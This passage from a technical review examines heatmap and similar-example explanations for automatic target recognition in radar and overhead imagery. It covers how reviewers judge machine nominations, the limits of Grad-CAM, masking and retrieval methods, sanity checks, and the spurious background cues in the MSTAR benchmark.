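# Heatmap and similar-example explanations for target recognition in overhead imagery

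## What a reviewer of machine-recognised targets has to decide

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects of military interest in sensor data and labels their type. Much of that data is overhead imagery, meaning images of the ground that aircraft, drones and satellites record by camera, infrared sensor or radar. Current systems mostly use neural networks, which learn from labelled example images and return a label without a reason. The person who has to act on the label often wants a reason, so developers add an explanation, usually a heatmap laid over the image or a few similar images from the training data. Whether the explanation helps depends on what the person has to decide and what they could have seen without it.

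### From image to nomination

In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trace the classic design of a radar ATR system to Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, in 1993. The first stage, prescreening, quickly sweeps the whole scene and discards ground that plainly holds no target. A common method flags each pixel that is much brighter than its surroundings. The threshold adjusts to the local background to keep the rate of false alarms constant. The next stage, discrimination, examines the flagged spots more closely and rejects those that come from clutter, the radar return from the ground and vegetation. Engineers now usually call these two stages together "detection". Classification then assigns each remaining object a type.

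The classifier receives a chip, a small image cut out of the scene around one object. MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of military vehicles, is the field's standard benchmark. Its chips measure 128 by 128 pixels at a resolution of one foot (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*). The vehicle sits in the middle and fills only a small part of the chip, so much of the classifier's input is ground.

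The classifier computes a score for each type in its training data, usually scaled so that the scores add up to one. The type with the highest score becomes the label, and the reviewer sees that score as the confidence. A confidence of 0.95 means that the other known types scored much lower. The reviewer can read it as a 95% chance of being right only if someone has checked such scores against outcomes. The classifier also gives every chip one of the known labels, even if the chip shows something else, unless the designers have built in a way to decline.

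A nomination is an object that the software has found and labelled, and that a human reviewer must accept or reject. Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues describe this setting from a defence contractor's perspective in *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*. Sensors deliver more data than people can look through. Algorithms, possibly from several vendors and of uneven reliability, highlight potential targets, and analysts judge whether the evidence supports or contradicts each one. Stramandinoli and colleagues think the analyst needs an explanation of the individual case to help verify that the target is the correct one.

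### What the reviewer can see

A camera image shows roughly what an eye would see from above in daylight and clear air. Infrared records heat, so a vehicle whose engine has just run stands out at night, while a cold one may be hard to distinguish from the background. Around sunrise and sunset, an object can be temporarily invisible in infrared because it is the same temperature as its surroundings. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. It works at night and through cloud, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf regard as decisive for military use.

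Radar images are hard for untrained people to read. Brightness depends on how much energy a surface sends back to the antenna. Smooth surfaces such as calm water look black and rough ground looks brighter, according to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR*, while man-made objects with right angles act as corner reflectors and show as bright spots. Because the radar looks sideways, the near side of a tall object appears shifted towards the sensor (layover), and areas the beam cannot reach appear as dark shadow. *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of tanks and quays in a harbour, where an interpreter has to work out the direction of the beam before separating shadow from dark water. Zhou and colleagues note that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly.

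American imagery analysts rate images on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9. Each level lists tasks that an analyst can do with an image of that quality. The IRARS Committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* has separate lists for each sensor. Telling a saloon car from an estate takes level 6 in visible light and level 7 in infrared. On radar, an analyst can tell a tank from a small support vehicle at level 6 and from a turreted armoured personnel carrier at level 7, but identifying the carrier's type takes level 9.

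The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* matches level 7 to a ground resolution of 20 to 40 centimetres and level 9 to less than 10 centimetres. MSTAR's one-foot resolution would fall at level 7, though the comparison is rough because the scale and the radar specification do not measure quite the same thing. Classifiers trained on MSTAR routinely give separate labels to the BTR-60 and the BTR-70, two Soviet personnel carriers. If the scale is roughly right, a reviewer may have to judge a label more specific than any they could assign from the chip themselves, and an explanation can influence them most in such cases.

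### Four ways a nomination can be wrong

The simplest error is to mistake a real object of another type for the one on the label because the two look alike. Radar engineers call such look-alikes "confuser vehicles", and *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) lists them among the known difficulties of ATR. People make this mistake too. In the IRARS guide, distinguishing an SA-2 air-defence missile transporter from a Scud-B ballistic missile transporter, when neither is carrying its missile, is a level 7 task in infrared.

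A spurious cue is a feature, such as the background, that goes with a label in the training data but does not belong to the object. If all the training images of one vehicle came from the same field, a model may assign the label from the field alone. The backgrounds in MSTAR correlate so strongly with the vehicle types that, as Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report, recognition rates can stay high with the target absent from the scene. A nomination that rests on such a cue may show an object quite unlike its label, and a reviewer who looks at the object has a fair chance of catching the mistake if the object is clear enough to identify.

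Looking more closely may not help a reviewer identify a decoy, because its maker designed it to be mistaken for a real target and has already considered what an observer will check. The multispectral version of NIIRS, for images in several wavelength bands, places telling tanks from three-dimensional tank decoys at level 7. On a poorer image, the reviewer may see no reason to reject the decoy. It is also unclear what an explanation could add, because the model may be relying on the same parts that the maker copied.

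Finally, the object may be of a type missing from the training data. The model can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so its answer will be wrong, sometimes with a high score. Standard tests barely measure this problem. One fault Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf find in MSTAR is that researchers know both the training and the test targets in advance. Larger datasets reduce the problem but don't remove it. ATRNet-STAR, a 2026 dataset that Zhou and colleagues list, covers 40 vehicle types to MSTAR's ten, but a model trained on it would still give any other type of vehicle one of those 40 labels.

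These errors can coincide. A decoy parked in a revetment, where real tanks usually stand, combines a copied shape with a familiar background.

### Two questions for people in experiments

A heatmap is an overlay marking the image areas that most influenced the model's output. It can show where the model found its evidence, but *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) points out that it doesn't show what the model did with that evidence.

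Similar examples are the training images that the model represents as closest to the image under review. The reviewer can compare the image with these known examples, and may notice that the resemblance is in the surroundings rather than the object.

Researchers test such explanations by asking participants about the image, the model or both. Participants judging the image might identify a bird's species or decide whether a scan shows a tumour. Those judging the model might predict which label it will choose, guess whether it is right, or report that it relies on an artefact in the data. Of the 68 experiments and other user studies of heatmaps that Müller reviewed, 54.4% involved questions about the model, 39.7% about the image and 5.9% about both. Benefits were less common where people had to judge the image, so a good result on one type of question is weak evidence about the other.

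A reviewer has to decide what the object in the image is. Knowing why the model chose its label can help, but does not settle that question. Suppose a heatmap highlights the dirt track beside a vehicle that the software has labelled a tank. If the vehicle is plainly a tank, the reviewer should accept the label, even though the model relied on the wrong evidence. If the vehicle is only an indistinct patch of bright returns, the same heatmap removes the main reason for believing the label, and it makes sense to reject it or request another image. A heatmap concentrated on the object suggests that the model did not rely on the background, but it offers little other reassurance, since look-alikes, decoys and unknown types can also produce one. All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what the model's output depended on.

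### Why overall accuracy misleads

Reviewers can make two kinds of error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the customary terms overreliance, for accepting a wrong machine output, and underreliance, for rejecting a right one. The wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers accept, measures overreliance. Overall accuracy counts both errors together, and an invented example shows what this can hide. Of 100 nominations, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Reviewers go through them once without explanations and once with them.

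| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right nominations accepted (of 80) | 72 (90%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Wrong nominations accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 83 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Acceptance threshold c | −0.64 | −1.32 |

Accuracy rises by a point even though wrong acceptances rise by half. Reviewers now reject six fewer correct nominations and accept five more wrong ones, and both kinds of mistake count equally in the accuracy figure. Few people would consider them equally serious when an accepted nomination can lead to an attack.

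The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human oversight of AI in general, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, to accepting or rejecting a machine's advice. The idea is that each nomination gives the reviewer an impression of how well founded it looks. Right nominations look better on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The reviewer accepts everything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their spread, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the share of right nominations accepted, F for the wrong-acceptance rate, and z for the function that turns a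 share into a number of standard deviations,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Without the explanation, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.50) is 0, which gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of −0.64. With it, z(0.975) is 1.96 and z(0.75) is 0.67, which gives a d′ of 1.29 and a c of −1.32. Sensitivity (d′) has barely changed, so reviewers tell right from wrong nominations no better than before. The threshold (c) has dropped by about 0.68, so they now accept less convincing nominations. The explanation has made all nominations look somewhat better founded, and telling reviewers to be less strict could have had the same effect on their decisions.

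The gain in accuracy also depends on the share of nominations that are right. With these acceptance rates, the explanation raises accuracy only if that share is above about 77%. If half the nominations were wrong, the explanation would lower accuracy from 70% to 61%. An opponent who sets out decoys changes that share, so a gain measured on a benchmark could become a loss in use even if reviewers behave the same way.

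An experiment with used cars found a pattern close to the invented one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1 that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw written explanations and the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. The first group decided correctly 61.8% of the time and the second 66.9%, though either would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice. Acceptance of correct advice was 67.8% in the first group and 77.4% in the second, and acceptance of wrong advice was 56.2% and 64.6%. By the formulas above, d′ was about 0.31 in the first group and 0.38 in the second, and the threshold was about −0.31 and −0.56, so most of the change is leniency.

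The experiment included only a third as much wrong advice as correct advice, so its evidence about wrong advice is weaker. The four groups did not differ significantly in how they handled wrong advice (p = .218). The separate verdicts, considered on their own, did have a detectable harmful effect. People overrode wrong advice in 35.8% of cases when they saw the verdicts and in 41.9% when they did not (p = .040).

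Such a shift is not inevitable. Berger and colleagues computed sensitivity and threshold for 16 explanation conditions from earlier experiments, most of them on written reviews, and found no clear overall pattern in either. Their figures also cover only cases in which a person's own answer differed from the machine's. Across ten datasets without explanations, these people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, so they were strict about accepting advice. A reviewer who sees the label from the start has no earlier answer to defend and may well be more lenient.

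## How heatmaps and similar examples are produced and checked

An explanation can help a reviewer tell right nominations from wrong ones only if it contains information that distinguishes them. The way the software computes a heatmap or a set of similar images limits how much of this information it can contain, and some of these limits are easy to miss on the screen.

### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used heatmap method. It works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into stacks of small grids called feature maps. The values in each map show where a particular pattern, such as a bright corner, occurs and how strongly. Later layers of the network respond to more complex patterns but have coarser grids. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer.

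The software runs the image through the network and records the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, together with the score y for a chosen label. It then calculates how much y would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients. Their average over the Z cells of a feature map gives that map's weight:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero:

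heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, the software stretches this small grid to the size of the image, blends neighbouring cells smoothly and adds colour.

Suppose a network had only two feature maps, one for bright corners with a weight of 0.5 and one for vegetation with a weight of −0.2. A cell with the values 4 and 1 would get 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with the values 0 and 3 would get −0.6, which becomes zero. The map therefore shows a reviewer what raised the score for "tank" but not what lowered it. The software can also compute a map for a rival label, and the reviewer can compare the two.

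The averaging step can hide objects when an image contains several, because each feature map gets a single weight for the whole image and the object with the larger gradients dominates that weight. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) cites a scene with five aircraft in which Grad-CAM marked only one. This is a problem for whole scenes, but much less of one for chips that contain a single vehicle.

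### Hiding parts of the image

Another way to make a heatmap is to hide part of the image and measure how the model's score changes. In the simplest version, occlusion, the software slides a patch across the image and reruns the model at each position. If the score for "tank" falls from 0.95 to 0.40 with the turret covered and to 0.93 with some grass covered, the drops are 0.55 and 0.02. Each pixel's value in the heatmap is the average drop over all the patches that covered it. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a buyer can apply it to a vendor's closed software.

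*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) replaced the sliding patch with thousands of random masks. The software multiplies each mask by the model's score for the masked image and adds up the results, so areas that were visible when the score was high come out bright. The masks' soft edges make the maps smooth, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors. LIME, another masking method, divides the image into segments of similar pixels. It then hides random combinations of segments and fits a linear equation that predicts the score based on which segments are visible. The coefficients show how much each segment matters. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (Taskin, Aptoula and Ertürk, 2023) points out that LIME is slow because it fits a new equation for every image, and that a linear equation misses effects that depend on combinations of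 segments.

All these methods must replace the hidden pixels with something, and the choice can distort the result. Klotz and colleagues covered part of a field in a satellite image with a black rectangle, and the model's score for farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image blacked out, the score was still 0.38. The training images contained no black rectangles, so the model's responses to them meant little. Black pixels also cause problems with other sensors. Klotz and colleagues note that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image. In a radar image, shadows and calm water look black, so blacking out part of a vehicle may add a false shadow instead of removing information.

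Masking can also understate the importance of a region. If the model can recognise a tank from either the turret or the hull alone, hiding just one of them barely changes the score, so both look unimportant.

### When the model outputs boxes

Many systems run a detector over the whole scene. The detector produces many candidate boxes, discards all but a few, and outputs those with labels. Hiding part of the scene may shift a box, change its label or remove it, so the drop in one label's score is no longer enough to measure the effect.

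Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted random masking to detectors under the name D-RISE. For each masked image, the software searches the candidate boxes for the one most like the original detection. Its measure of likeness is a product:

similarity = box overlap × label similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Label similarity measures how closely their label probabilities match. Objectness is the detector's score for whether the box contains any kind of object, and the method omits it for detectors that don't produce one. The similarity is the product of these factors, so one low factor makes it low. For example, 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 is about 0.07. The highest similarity for each mask becomes that mask's weight, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of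 the masks.

A D-RISE map therefore mixes evidence about where the object is with evidence about what it is. An area may be bright because it helps the detector place the edge of the box, even if it has no bearing on the label. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) separates these influences with a gradient-based toolkit that makes one map for the label and one for each of the four numbers that define the box. The label map is the relevant one for a reviewer who doubts the vehicle type.

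D-RISE can explain a box or label that the detector did not choose. Petsiuk and colleagues used this to examine why a detector had labelled a television as a microwave oven. They subtracted the map for one label from the map for the other and found that the surroundings had caused the confusion. An analyst could compare the maps for "tank" and "truck" in the same way for a disputed nomination. Grad-CAM did poorly when they applied it to YOLOv3, a common detector, because the map for one person also lit up other people in the picture.

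### What a 4×4 map can separate

Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on the 128-pixel MSTAR chips. ResNet-18 halves the width and height of its input five times, so a 128-pixel chip becomes a 4 by 4 grid in which each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A vehicle 45 pixels long spans about 1.4 cells.

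MSTAR vehicles sit in the middle of the chip, so such a vehicle straddles the four central cells. If it is 20 pixels wide, it covers 900 of their 4,096 pixels, or 22%. The rest is ground, much of it possibly in the vehicle's radar shadow. One would therefore expect a heatmap with a bright centre whether the model relies on the turret, the shadow or the grass beside the tracks. Only reliance on the outer parts of the chip would look clearly different, and even that difference is blurred because each cell also draws on pixels well outside its own square. Smooth enlargement hides these limits by spreading Grad-CAM's 16 numbers over 16,384 pixels, so the reviewer sees a soft glow with a definite centre.

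A network that shrinks its input less gives a finer grid. VGG, an older design that Selvaraju and colleagues used, would turn the same chip into 8 by 8 cells, and the vehicle would span 2.8 of them. Grad-CAM can also use an earlier layer of the same network, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps distinguish much less well between labels. In *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a systematic review of explainable AI in remote sensing, Höhl, Obadic and colleagues describe one of the variants developed for radar. It shrinks the image to the size of the feature maps instead of enlarging the feature maps, and they report that it locates radar targets more precisely than Grad-CAM.

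Other methods assign a value to every pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the label's score and divides it among the cells of each earlier layer in turn until every pixel has a share. DeepLIFT does something similar with the difference between the image and a blank reference image. Klotz and colleagues timed both, along with three coarser methods, on satellite images of 120 by 120 pixels:

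| Method | What limits the detail | Seconds per image | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Cells of the last layer | 0.12 | Coarse; merges separate objects |
| DeepLIFT | Single pixels | 0.26 | Depends on the reference image |
| LRP | Single pixels | 0.38 | Similar maps for different labels |
| Occlusion | Size of the patch | 2.04 | Depends on what fills the patch |
| LIME | Size of the segments | 28.63 | Slow; also depends on the fill |

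LRP's maps change little when the software computes them for another label. This is a serious weakness for a reviewer, because a sharp map that looks much the same for "tank" and "truck" gives no reason to prefer either label. Klotz and colleagues measured this change on a scale where higher is better. LRP scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on the three datasets, and Grad-CAM scored between 0.71 and 0.83.

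Masking can be as fine as the user wants, but finer masking takes more runs of the model. The occlusion patch in these timings was 50 by 50 pixels, which would hide the whole vehicle in the example above. An 8-pixel patch moved 4 pixels at a time would need 961 runs for one 128-pixel chip, and each patch might hide too little to change the score. LIME used 15 segments, so the average segment was about the size of a 31-by-31-pixel square, hardly finer than Grad-CAM's cells.

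For D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks built from a 16 by 16 grid. Explaining every detection in an image took 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, another common detector. When they refined the grid to 30 by 30, the maps became speckled, because finer grids need more masks to average out the noise. This is a bigger problem for wide overhead scenes, which need finer grids. In a scene 1,600 pixels across, each cell of a 16 by 16 grid would be 100 pixels wide, more than twice the length of the vehicle.

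### Finding similar training images

To find similar examples, the software needs a measure of similarity, and comparing raw pixels works badly. Two pictures of the same type of vehicle differ at almost every pixel if one vehicle has turned slightly. The usual solution is to compare the network's internal description of each image. Just before the output, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, its feature vector f. The software stores this vector for every training image, computes it for the new image, and measures the distance between them:

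d(x, x′) = √ Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′))²

The training images with the smallest distances are the similar examples.

*Example-Based Explainable AI and its Application for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2023) applies this to satellite images under the name "What I Know". It was tested on EuroSAT, a collection of 64×64-pixel satellite images with ten labels such as forest, river and highway. A small convolutional network reached 95.7% accuracy and represented each image as 32 numbers. The method uses these numbers to find the training images nearest to the new one, searching only those to which the network gives the same label. The matches mostly looked sensible, with rivers of similar width and housing of similar density. Matching by raw pixels instead returned smoother, more uniform images, because a detailed pattern counts as different unless it lines up exactly.

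Some of the less convincing matches were informative. For one field, the retrieved example was a field of another colour, which suggests that colour mattered little to the network for that kind of land. For a pasture that the network had mistaken for a river, the retrieved example was a river. This mismatch was a useful warning because a person can see that pastures and rivers look different. The warning would be much weaker if the network confused two vehicles that look alike.

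Restricting the search to the predicted label can also hide how close a decision was. Suppose the software labels a chip BTR-70, and the five nearest images from all types are three BTR-70s and two BTR-60s. Those images show the reviewer that the decision was close and what the rival looks like. A search within the predicted label would return five BTR-70s even if the vehicle were a BTR-60, so the examples' shared label is no evidence that the prediction is correct. The 2023 paper acknowledges a related problem with an earlier test of retrieval methods. The test counts how often the retrieved image belongs to the same class, so "What I Know" scores 100% by design.

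Searching all labels does not fully solve the problem. Training pushes the network to group images by label in its last layers, so the nearest neighbours will usually share the predicted label, even when that label is wrong. The software could take its vectors from an earlier layer, where the groups overlap more, but the resemblance would then have less to do with the decision. The search also always returns a nearest image, even for an object unlike anything in the training data. The 2023 paper suggests treating an unusually large distance as a warning, but the scale of these distances differs from model to model, and the paper gives no threshold.

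In all these cases, the examples are chosen after the network has classified the image. Other classifiers use examples to produce the label. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier finds the k closest training images and assigns the most common label among them, so the images shown are the ones that determined the label. Prototype networks learn a set of typical image parts and score each label by how closely the new image matches its prototypes. Höhl and colleagues describe a version for remote sensing that also accounts for where the matching part lies in the image.

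Similar examples do not show whether the software matched the vehicles or the ground around them. One remedy is a heatmap of the similarity itself. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes XAITK, an open-source toolkit from Kitware, an American software company, that includes this kind of heatmap. The toolkit hides parts of an image and measures how much its similarity to another image changes. It also offers occlusion and RISE for classifiers and D-RISE for detectors.

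### Randomising the model

Researchers check heatmaps indirectly because they don't know a network's true reasons for its output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests. In the first, researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, either layer by layer or all at once, and compute the heatmap again. If the map barely changes, it cannot have depended much on what the network learned. In the second, they train a network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of a properly trained network.

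Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are popular, but both are largely insensitive to the model's weights, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Guided Backpropagation traces the score back to individual pixels and blocks negative signals along the way, which produces crisp outlines of objects. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these outlines by the coarse Grad-CAM map to get sharp detail. Because neither method depends much on the weights, the sharpness that makes them attractive may come mostly from edges in the picture.

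However, the result depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with two objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. In these tests, Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When an image contains a single prominent object, as an MSTAR chip does, almost any method will highlight it, whether or not the network is trained.

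The tests also work on other kinds of model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to detectors, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that random weights made D-RISE maps unintelligible. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies weight randomisation to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and the transformer's maps changed a great deal. Passing the tests rules out one serious fault, but it doesn't show that a map is right. Höhl and colleagues cite a remote-sensing study in which Grad-CAM passed the tests with random weights and shuffled labels but scored poorly when the researchers removed the areas it had marked.

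### Deleting pixels and pointing at objects

A deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those brightest on the heatmap, and tracks the model's score. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should drop sharply early on, so the area under the score curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Localisation tests compare the heatmap with the object's known position. The simplest, the pointing game, counts how often the heatmap's brightest point falls on the object.

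Petsiuk and colleagues ran all three tests on YOLOv3 with ordinary photographs. D-RISE hit the object's outline 85% of the time and Grad-CAM 42%. D-RISE scored 0.56 on insertion and 0.04 on deletion, compared with 0.41 and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. The insertion and deletion tests favor D-RISE because they hide pixels, as D-RISE does to build its maps. They also share a weakness of masking, which is that the model may be reacting to the strange fill rather than to the loss of information.

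Localisation tests measure faithfulness only if the model relies on the object. If it relies on the background, a faithful map should miss the object, and the pointing game counts that as a failure. The test is also almost uninformative on chips with a centred target, because a method that always marked the centre, without using the model, would score close to 100%.

Padmanabhan and colleagues computed maps for three detectors with four gradient methods, ranked the methods by deletion and insertion scores, and asked 52 people which of two maps they considered better. The method with the best scores was also the participants' favourite for only one of the three detectors. For Faster R-CNN, the participants preferred a method that ranked third of four by score. For two of the detectors, their favourite was a smoothed form of Guided Backpropagation, which belongs to the family of methods that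 had trouble with random weights. People may simply like crisp outlines. Neither ranking shows whether a map would help anyone reject a wrong label, and automated scores predict human performance poorly.

### The 2025 comparison on satellite scenes

Klotz and colleagues tested the scores used to rate heatmaps. They trained ResNet networks on three collections of satellite images with land-cover labels such as forest or farmland, made heatmaps with the five methods in the table above, and rated them on ten scores. They then disturbed the images or the networks. A good score should stay about the same after a slight disturbance that leaves the predicted label unchanged, but change after a strong one that alters the label. A combined figure from 0 to 1 shows how well each score met these expectations.

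The two localisation scores did worst, at 0.51 and 0.52. When one type of land fills the whole image, any map lies "on the object" and gets a perfect score. Two scores based on removing pixels reached 0.56 and 0.60. One of them improved to 0.75 when the researchers filled the gaps with the image's average value instead of black and removed the least important areas first. Two randomisation scores reached 0.60 and 0.68. The two most dependable scores, at 0.68 and 0.79, measured whether a map stays stable when the image has a little added noise.

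Stability is only limited evidence that a heatmap method is good, however. On two of the three collections, maps made of random numbers scored higher on one of the stability measures than any real method. Klotz and colleagues warn that a reliable score may not be valid, and they treat their rankings as indicative.

Grad-CAM performed best overall and was recommended as a general starting point because it is fast, versatile and easy to read. That advice transfers only partly to target recognition, since none of the three collections contains radar images or vehicle types. A 4 by 4 grid can show roughly which side of a picture is forest, but it is too coarse to show a vehicle. However, a localisation score would be more informative for a vehicle, which has a clear outline and fills only a small part of the chip, than for a forest that fills the frame, where the score is automatically perfect.

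### Judging maps by eye

Few researchers run any of these checks. Höhl and colleagues found that most work in remote sensing relies on anecdotal evidence, often a few maps that were chosen arbitrarily or cherry-picked. They identified one user study, in which five experts judged explanations of a crop model, and 15 studies that used numerical scores.

In a typical example from ATR, Fein-Ashley and colleagues added attention modules, which give more weight to some features than to others, to ResNet-18 and compared Grad-CAM maps for four sample chips. The plain network's maps fell partly on clutter, and the researchers concluded that this network learned from seemingly random areas while the modified networks learned from the entire vehicle. If the chips entered the network at their original size and the maps came from its last layer, as is usual, each map was computed on a grid of only 16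 cells, which could hardly distinguish the entire vehicle from part of it. The best module raised accuracy from 97.26% to 97.66%, about ten more correct answers on 2,425 test images, which is too small a difference to confirm that the networks rely on different areas of the image.

Hu and colleagues use a hypothetical example to describe the problem heatmaps are supposed to solve. Two models detect aircraft in overhead imagery equally well, but one relies on wings and engines and the other on the shadow of a particular aircraft. Heatmaps might reveal the second model's reliance on shadow before it fails on a cloudy day. In their demonstration, Hu and colleagues compared two detectors on VisDrone, a collection of drone images. The maps suggested that one relied mainly on pedestrians' heads and feet and the other on their torsos. There was no independent evidence of what either detector used,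 so the comparison could not show that the maps were correct.

Petsiuk and colleagues created such evidence by putting a coloured dot at one corner of the box around every fire hydrant or stop sign in YOLOv3's training images. On normal images, the detector's precision for the two objects fell by 11% and 13% relative to normal training, while its precision for other objects was unaffected. The researchers then moved the dot around in new images. In one, the detector detected a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map correctly marked the dot. The dot was easy for a heatmap to expose because it was small, distinct and separate from any object. Ground that surrounds a vehicle on every side would be much harder to expose, especially on a grid of 16 cells.

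## Computer tests of what recognition models rely on

In MSTAR, the ground around each vehicle is a spurious cue, though nobody added it deliberately, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with their coloured dots. American defence laboratories recorded this radar collection from an aircraft in the 1990s. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, estimate that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on it. For over twenty years, researchers have tried to work out how much of the success on MSTAR comes from the vehicles and how much from the ground around them.

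### The benchmark and its grass

In the standard test, a network learns from 3,671 chips taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, then labels 3,203 chips taken at 15 degrees. Networks now label about 99% of the second set correctly (Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*). The same 14 individual vehicles, of ten types, appear in both sets, according to the serial numbers listed by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf.

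The vehicles stood on flat grass, and most of the public images come from a single location, according to Liu and colleagues. The grass's height, density and water content still vary from patch to patch, and they affect how strongly it reflects radar. If each vehicle type stood on its own patch in both the training and the test images, a network could learn to recognize the patch instead of the vehicle. Nobody can check this directly, because the relevant details of the collection are not public.

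According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) discovered that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. In 2018, F. Zhou and three co-authors trained a network on clutter alone, and it labelled more than 40% of the chips correctly, against 10% for guessing. That year, Heiligers and Huizing made Grad-CAM heatmaps for a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. They also reported 97.2% accuracy from the vehicle alone and 77.0% from its shadow alone. The vehicle, the shadow and the grass all carry information about the vehicle type, so a network could score highly by relying on almost any mixture of the three.

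Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) responded by building a new collection, described in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*. They imaged large scale models of three military vehicles, using different laboratory backgrounds for training and testing so that memorising the background would not help a network.

### Hiding the vehicle, the shadow or the clutter

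In a later study, *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR chips and then blacked out parts of the test images. They used an existing set of outlines to separate the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter. The network classified 98% of the whole chips correctly, 27% with the vehicle hidden and 33% with the clutter hidden. Taken at face value, these results mean the network relied on the clutter almost as much as on the vehicle.

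However, the network also scored only 34% when it was given the vehicle alone, although Heiligers and Huizing had shown that the vehicle is enough for 97.2%. It had not been trained on mostly black chips, and some of its answers suggest that it fell back on a default label. It recognised the D7 bulldozer in 80% of cases from the shadow alone but in none when the clutter was also visible, although extra information should not make recognition worse. The network probably tended to answer "D7" for very dark chips, which would count as correct whenever the chip did show a D7. It also recognised the ZIL truck 97% of the time with the vehicle hidden, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may choose "ZIL" when it is unsure.

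Another complication is that some radar echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and the image places them beside the vehicle. A network that uses the pixels around a vehicle may therefore be using real information about its shape. Belloni and colleagues could not separate this effect from the correlation between grass and vehicle type. Their network recognised 70% of BTR-70 personnel carriers from clutter alone, and they consider the correlation a possible reason.

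### Dividing the score between regions

Hiding one region at a time can mislead when regions work together. A network might need the contrast between a vehicle and the grass, for example, and hiding either would destroy it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who contributed to it. They computed the network's score for the correct type with every combination of regions visible. The share of the clutter is its average contribution over all the orders in which the regions could appear. With C for clutter, V for vehicle, S for shadow, and f for the score when only the listed regions are visible, the clutter's contribution is

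φ(C) = ⅓ [f(C) − f(none)] + ⅙ [f(C,V) − f(V)] + ⅙ [f(C,S) − f(S)] + ⅓ [f(C,V,S) − f(V,S)].

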